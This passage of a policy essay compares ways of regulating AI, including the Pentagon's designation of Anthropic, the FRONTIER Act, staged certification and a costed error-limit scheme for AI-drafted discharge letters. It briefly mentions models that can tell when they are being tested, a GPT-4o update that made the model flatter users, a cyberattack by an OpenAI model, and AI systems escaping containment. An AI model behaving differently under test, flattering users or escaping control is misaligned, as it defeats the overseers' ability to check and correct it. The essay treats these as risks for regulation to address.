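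Foreign customers also learned that the American government could cut them off. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that countries' need for "tech sovereignty" was a major topic at the G7 summit the following week, although leaders knew they couldn't rely only on domestic models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised its willingness to "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use". Buyers who fear another withdrawal may spread their purchases among more vendors, so the order could eventually make the world market less concentrated.

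### The Defense Department's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic had already lost a major customer by then. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, but its terms barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. In February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept this condition, and the company refused.

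On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The designation also restricts defence contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

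The department's demand began as a condition for every vendor. Stopping its own purchases of Claude would have been an ordinary purchasing decision, but by naming Anthropic as a risk, the department also took the choice away from contractors who may have been satisfied with Claude and its terms.

Hegseth had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Lin called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law.

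The central question in the appeals case was whether a supply-chain risk has to involve bad intent. The 2018 law describes somebody who might sabotage or manipulate a system to disrupt it or deny its use. The majority held that Anthropic's actions matter regardless of its reasons. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had meant to stop people who act deceptively. CCIA, a technology industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling treats open contract terms like sabotage.

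CCIA represents companies that sell to the government, but its concern seems justified. Nearly every AI company forbids some uses of its models and can block them, so the majority's reading could apply to most of the department's other AI suppliers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would rehear the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed earlier rulings for the executive branch. Meanwhile, the department has one fewer leading AI company to buy from. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

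### Who gains leverage from a list?

A government that approves AI products one by one can reward or punish a company without showing that its product has passed or failed any test. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives one political party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other party's. Outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism while the criteria for choosing early users remain secret.

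A published performance requirement makes favouritism harder because a company can challenge a refusal, though a vague requirement gives less protection. Transformer accepts that governments need some power to stop a dangerous product quickly. That power is easier to trust if a court can compare its use with a written standard.

Vendors gain leverage when customers can't easily do without them. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) investigates FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. In late 2024, reviewers wrote that poor documentation left them with a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the service anyway, partly because agencies were already using it.

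FedRAMP's review of the Microsoft service had gone on for five years, and the program lacked the resources to continue, according to ProPublica. Two outside assessors paid by Microsoft had recommended the service, although a former reviewer said they couldn't fully examine it. Makers of building products similarly paid the body that certified the panels on Grenfell Tower. Microsoft says it stands by its products.

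A small firm with the same gaps in its paperwork would probably have had to fix them or leave the market. An approved list can favour incumbents regardless of fees, because a regulator finds it much harder to reject a product that its own government already depends on.

Low introductory prices can also make agencies dependent on a vendor. In 2025, agencies could buy ChatGPT for $1, Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. ProPublica compares these offers to Microsoft's free trial of a security upgrade for federal customers, who then found it costly to switch and had to pay higher fees when the trial ended. Few small firms can afford to sell at a loss in the hope of charging more later. The General Services Administration, which negotiates government-wide software deals through its OneGov programme, did not sign its first direct OneGov contract with a small business until October 2026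 (Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

A threat to remove a product is credible only if its users have an alternative. The Defense Department could order Claude removed within 180 days because other companies were ready to supply AI models, while agencies that had built their work around GCC High could not switch as easily. The same applies to a performance requirement, because a health service would hesitate to enforce its limit on omitted drugs against the only tool its hospitals used. To keep the threat credible, it would need some hospitals to use a second tool, preferably one that runs on a different model.

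## How could the two approaches be combined?

A rule can name products and also set requirements for how they behave. China's register already does both, and so does the FDA when it authorises a device together with a plan for changing it. Proposals for the most capable AI models combine the approaches in several ways, and some would add checks on the company that makes the product.

### Making firms manage their own risks

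Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI varies too much and changes too fast for fixed designs or uniform performance tests to work across all of it. A regulator has to know in advance what will go wrong and why to write either kind of rule. If it bans developers from using data on race, for example, a model can still discriminate by inferring race from zip codes, and the ban may stop the developer from checking whether it does.

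Coglianese and Crum would rely mainly on management-based regulation, in which each firm writes a plan for managing its own risks. Regulators could read the plan, and outside auditors could check it. The duties would grow with the danger, so a film recommender might face almost none, while a riskier system might need a regulator to approve its plan. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona street at night in 2018, and suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more night-time testing.

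They still allow performance requirements for narrow tasks. AI-assisted brakes can be given the same test as any other brakes, and a law could require a chatbot to mention a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves.

The main worry about this approach is that a firm can produce excellent paperwork without making its product any safer, as the Nimrod safety case showed. However, Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in American states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to plan for hazards. Researchers could tell whether those plans worked because pollution and illness can be measured, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI developer's plan has prevented a disaster.

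### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license private companies to regulate AI firms. The government would set the outcome, and each AI firm would have to hire a licensed regulator, which would choose how to achieve that outcome.

For the discharge letters, the health service would set the limit of 1 omission in 1,000, and each maker would hire one of several licensed regulators. One regulator might have people read the letters, while another might build better software for finding omissions. The service would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients kept exceeding the limit. Private regulators could probably pay technical staff more than a government can, and would have a reason to find cheaper tests.

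The regulators would also have a reason to be lenient, because makers could switch to another one. The government might come to depend on the regulators it supervises, since they would employ most of the people who understood the tests. The threat of losing a licence should work fairly well for missing drugs, because a lenient regulator's clients would soon have bad results. It would work much less well for rare disasters, because a lenient regulator could keep a clean record for years before one happened.

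### Approval in stages

*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts aircraft certification to AI models. It would apply to any model that a firm plans to train with more than a set amount of computation, and would work like this:

1. Before training, the firm describes the model, gives a timeline and estimates how its abilities will develop. The regulator authorises training once it has verified the agreed safety and security measures.
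2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements that the model must meet before release, and the firm plans an experiment to demonstrate each one.
3. After training, the firm runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card", which states how the firm may release it and what safety measures must continue afterwards.

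The regulator would approve a named model based on written behavioural requirements that the developer knew before the final tests. That would be a big improvement on the secret American framework. Because the process would start before training, somebody would also check the firm's security before there was a dangerous model to steal.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that firms might use a model internally without permission, that a computation threshold might catch harmless models, and that the process could slow American innovation. The hardest problem is writing a list of requirements that are each specific enough to test and together cover everything that matters. Aviation regulators developed their standards over decades of flights and accidents, but nobody has an equivalent list for a general-purpose model. The experiments could also be misleading if models can tell they are being tested.

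### Regulating the developer

Anton Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, argues against judging products one at a time. The knowledge that makes a model a good tutor can also help a criminal, and product rules offer no good way to weigh that benefit against the risk. They can also miss harm that builds up across many products. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, a review of any single phone or app would not have shown it. Product rules also generally apply to what a firm sells, so they don't stop a developer from running a dangerous model inside the company.

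Leicht would instead regulate what goes into AI, including computing power, data and the companies that build the models. For example, developers might have to disclose how they make safety decisions, whatever products they sell.

Leicht admits that this means accepting "some preventable near-future harms". That is a lot to ask of a patient whose discharge letter leaves out a blood thinner, and even a very responsible developer can supply a model that writes such letters badly. But a country can regulate developers to address the dangers of general-purpose models and still let its health service set an error limit for discharge letters. Leicht's concern that product rules use up political support and burden developers applies more to broad laws than to the conditions a hospital sets for the software it uses.

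### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed bill in Congress, combines several of these ideas. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

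The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties by developer size, and larger developers must also meet the duties of smaller ones.

| Developer | Which companies it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of release |
| Large frontier | Over three years, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
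| Very large frontier | Over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The verification organisations resemble Hadfield and Clark's private regulators. Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that the organisations would compete under one public standard. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that testing methods could change without a new law.

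That standard is vague, though. It requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, and two competent organisations could easily disagree about whether the developer has done so. An organisation can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to fall short, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But injured people could sue it only for wilful misconduct, so the main deterrent against careless verification has to be the threat of losing the licence.

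The computation threshold could also become outdated. The Commerce Department can raise it but not lower it. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, some dangerous models could fall below the threshold, and only Congress could change the law to cover them.

The bill only partly addresses silent updates. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights, that calls for a new risk assessment. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users would probably not have counted. For the largest developers, the verification organisation must also report within seven days if it decides that changes to a model have invalidated its earlier findings.

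The bill's emergency powers are much better designed than the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to identify the model, explain the restriction and state what would end it. An order could be limited to certain users or uses. By default, it would also cover new models made by altering the named model's weights, so a developer couldn't escape it by retraining and renaming the model.

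According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government would be able to see many problems but act only on large events. A tool that left drugs out of thousands of letters would not count as a catastrophic risk if each incident harmed only one patient.

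### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

A confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published in October, would also rely on outside evaluators, whom developers could pay as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the evaluators would need no licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department could do little to stop this, because it could never set standards for the evaluators.

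To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. After what happened in June, Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a judge involved first. But if a danger is imminent, it seems better to let the government act at once and justify itself soon afterwards, as the FRONTIER Act does. Hashim does credit the draft with stronger provisions on developers' security and on AI systems that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

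Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

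| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers review** | Computation used in training, then the developer's revenue and spending | Periodic evaluation of frontier developers and their models | Not settled in public; the bill covers models with the most advanced capabilities |
| **Who tests** | Licensed organisations, for the largest developers | Registered evaluators without a licence | In dispute |
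| **Who may block a model** | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, with a right to challenge it in court |

A separate House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill to a cyberattack by an OpenAI model.

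### A combined scheme for discharge letters

These bills deal with catastrophes, so a health service would still need its own rule for discharge letters. The example below uses assumed figures to show how a list of approved products and an error limit could work together. Suppose the service has 100 hospitals, which together produce 100,000 letters a month. Product X drafts the letters at 80 of them and product Y at the other 20.

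Product X's entry on the approved list allows it to draft letters for adult patients, in the record systems on which it has been tested, as long as it omits a prescribed drug from at most 1 draft in 1,000. A similar limit applies to drafts that include drugs the patient should no longer take. To join the list, X must produce 6,300 drafts with no more than two omissions. The service chooses and pays the people who read the drafts. It also records which model, system prompt and settings X uses, but X can stay on the list when these change.

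**Changes.** What X's maker has to do depends on what it wants to change.

| Change | Notice to the health service | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Can't affect the draft, such as a new colour scheme | Entry in a quarterly log | None |
| Might affect the draft, such as a reworded system prompt | Five working days before release | Readers check 1,000 new drafts made from old records; four omissions block the change |
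| New underlying model or new group of patients | 30 days before release | The full test of 6,300 drafts |
| Urgent repair | The same day | Release first, then take the usual test within two weeks |

The rule for urgent repairs copies FedRAMP's preference for patching before validation. The 1,000-draft test is deliberately small, so it can detect only large failures. It would almost always stop a tool that omitted a drug from 1 draft in 100, but would pass a tool with twice the permitted omission rate about 86 per cent of the time.

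**Monitoring.** Each month, readers check 1,000 randomly chosen drafts from each tool against the patients' records. The service also sends a few fixed prompts to each tool's underlying model every hour, using one of the cheap methods for detecting changes. If an alarm goes off and nobody has given notice of a change, readers check another 1,000 drafts straight away.

**Suspension.** If readers find four omissions in any of these samples of 1,000, the tool must stop drafting the medication section that day, though it can still write the rest of the letter. Nobody at the service decides whether to enforce the limit, so the maker's size and political connections should not matter. A good tool, with a true omission rate of 1 in 2,000, would have about a 2 per cent chance of being suspended by mistake over a year of monthly samples. The service lifts the suspension once the maker has changed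 the tool to fix the fault and the tool has passed the test for that change.

The second supplier's product, Y, runs on a different company's model. Every hospital has already connected Y to its records, and Y's maker must be able to triple its output within a day.

### A silent update

The company that supplies X's model changes it without telling anyone, including X's maker. X used to omit a drug from 1 draft in 2,000 and now omits one from 1 in 100, which sets off an alarm when the hourly prompts are run.

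By the end of the day X has written about 2,700 drafts. On Tuesday ten readers check 1,000 of these, which have a 99 per cent chance of containing at least four omissions. The service suspends X's medication section that evening. By then X has written about 5,300 drafts, and about 53 of them are missing a drug instead of the usual three. Rechecking all the drafts takes about 440 hours and costs $44,000 at $100 an hour.

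If the hourly prompts miss the change, the monthly sample should still catch it. Readers checking about 33 drafts a day would take about 12 days on average to find a fourth omission. By then, X would have left drugs out of about 320 drafts, so the alarm is well worth a few dollars a year.

A smaller change is much harder to catch. If X's omission rate rises only to 2 in 1,000, each monthly sample has about a 14 per cent chance of triggering a suspension, and the chance of at least one suspension in six months is about 60 per cent. The service should therefore also check the yearly total, which at that rate would be about 24 omissions in 12,000 drafts, twice the limit.

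### A vendor withdrawal

If the government ordered the supplier of Product X's model to shut the model down immediately, as it did with Fable 5, Product X would stop working at 80 hospitals.

Product Y can go from 20,000 letters a month to 60,000, which is enough to keep serving its own 20 hospitals and take over half of the letters at the other 80. Doctors there write the remaining letters themselves, about 17 a day at each hospital. That is unpleasant but probably manageable, and much better than writing all of them. Readers should take extra samples from the hospitals that have just switched, because Y may not handle their local abbreviations correctly.

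Meanwhile, X's maker moves to another company's model and puts X through the full test, which takes ten readers about a week and a half. It could avoid most of that delay by having X tested on a spare model in advance. The checking would cost $52,500, which seems cheap for a tool that 80 hospitals depend on, though the maker would have to repeat the test whenever the spare model changed.

### What the scheme costs

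Suppose each tool has one minor change a month, two new models a year and two unexplained alarms a year. If a reader takes five minutes per draft and costs $100 an hour, the yearly cost for both tools is:

| Check | Drafts read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly samples | 24,000 | $200,000 |
| Minor changes | 24,000 | $200,000 |
| New models | 25,200 | $210,000 |
| Unexplained alarms | 4,000 | $33,000 |
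| Total | 77,200 | $643,000 |

That is about 54 cents per letter, plus $105,000 at the start to test both tools for the list. The amount of reading is roughly the same as in a full 3,000-letter test of just one tool every fortnight. The scheme saves work by keeping the large tests for the changes most likely to matter.

The table leaves out the staff who run the scheme, the work of connecting both tools to every hospital's records, and the price of Y's spare capacity. These could easily cost more than the reading. The service could recover the money by charging makers a fee for each letter instead of a large fee to join the list, so a small maker wouldn't have to pay much before it had customers.

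### What the scheme still misses

Some dangerous errors are too rare, or too concentrated in particular patient groups, for these samples to detect. Hospitals would therefore have to report every tenfold overdose they noticed. The service could also take larger samples from groups such as dialysis patients, but it would have to know which groups to sample.

X's maker also decides whether a change could affect the draft, and it might judge wrongly, as Boeing did about MCAS. The hourly prompts check only the underlying model, so a change to how X reads hospital records could go unnoticed until the monthly sample. Readers also miss some omissions, and X and Y may make the same mistakes even though they use different models.

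The limit applies to drafts, so the service would also need to check some signed letters, in case doctors become careless about correcting the drafts. A draft can list every drug correctly and still leave out a follow-up appointment or explain a diagnosis badly. The service can add a limit for each such failure once it knows about it. Until then it depends partly on the makers to look for new ones, so it should also require them to do the sort of risk planning that Coglianese and Crum recommend.
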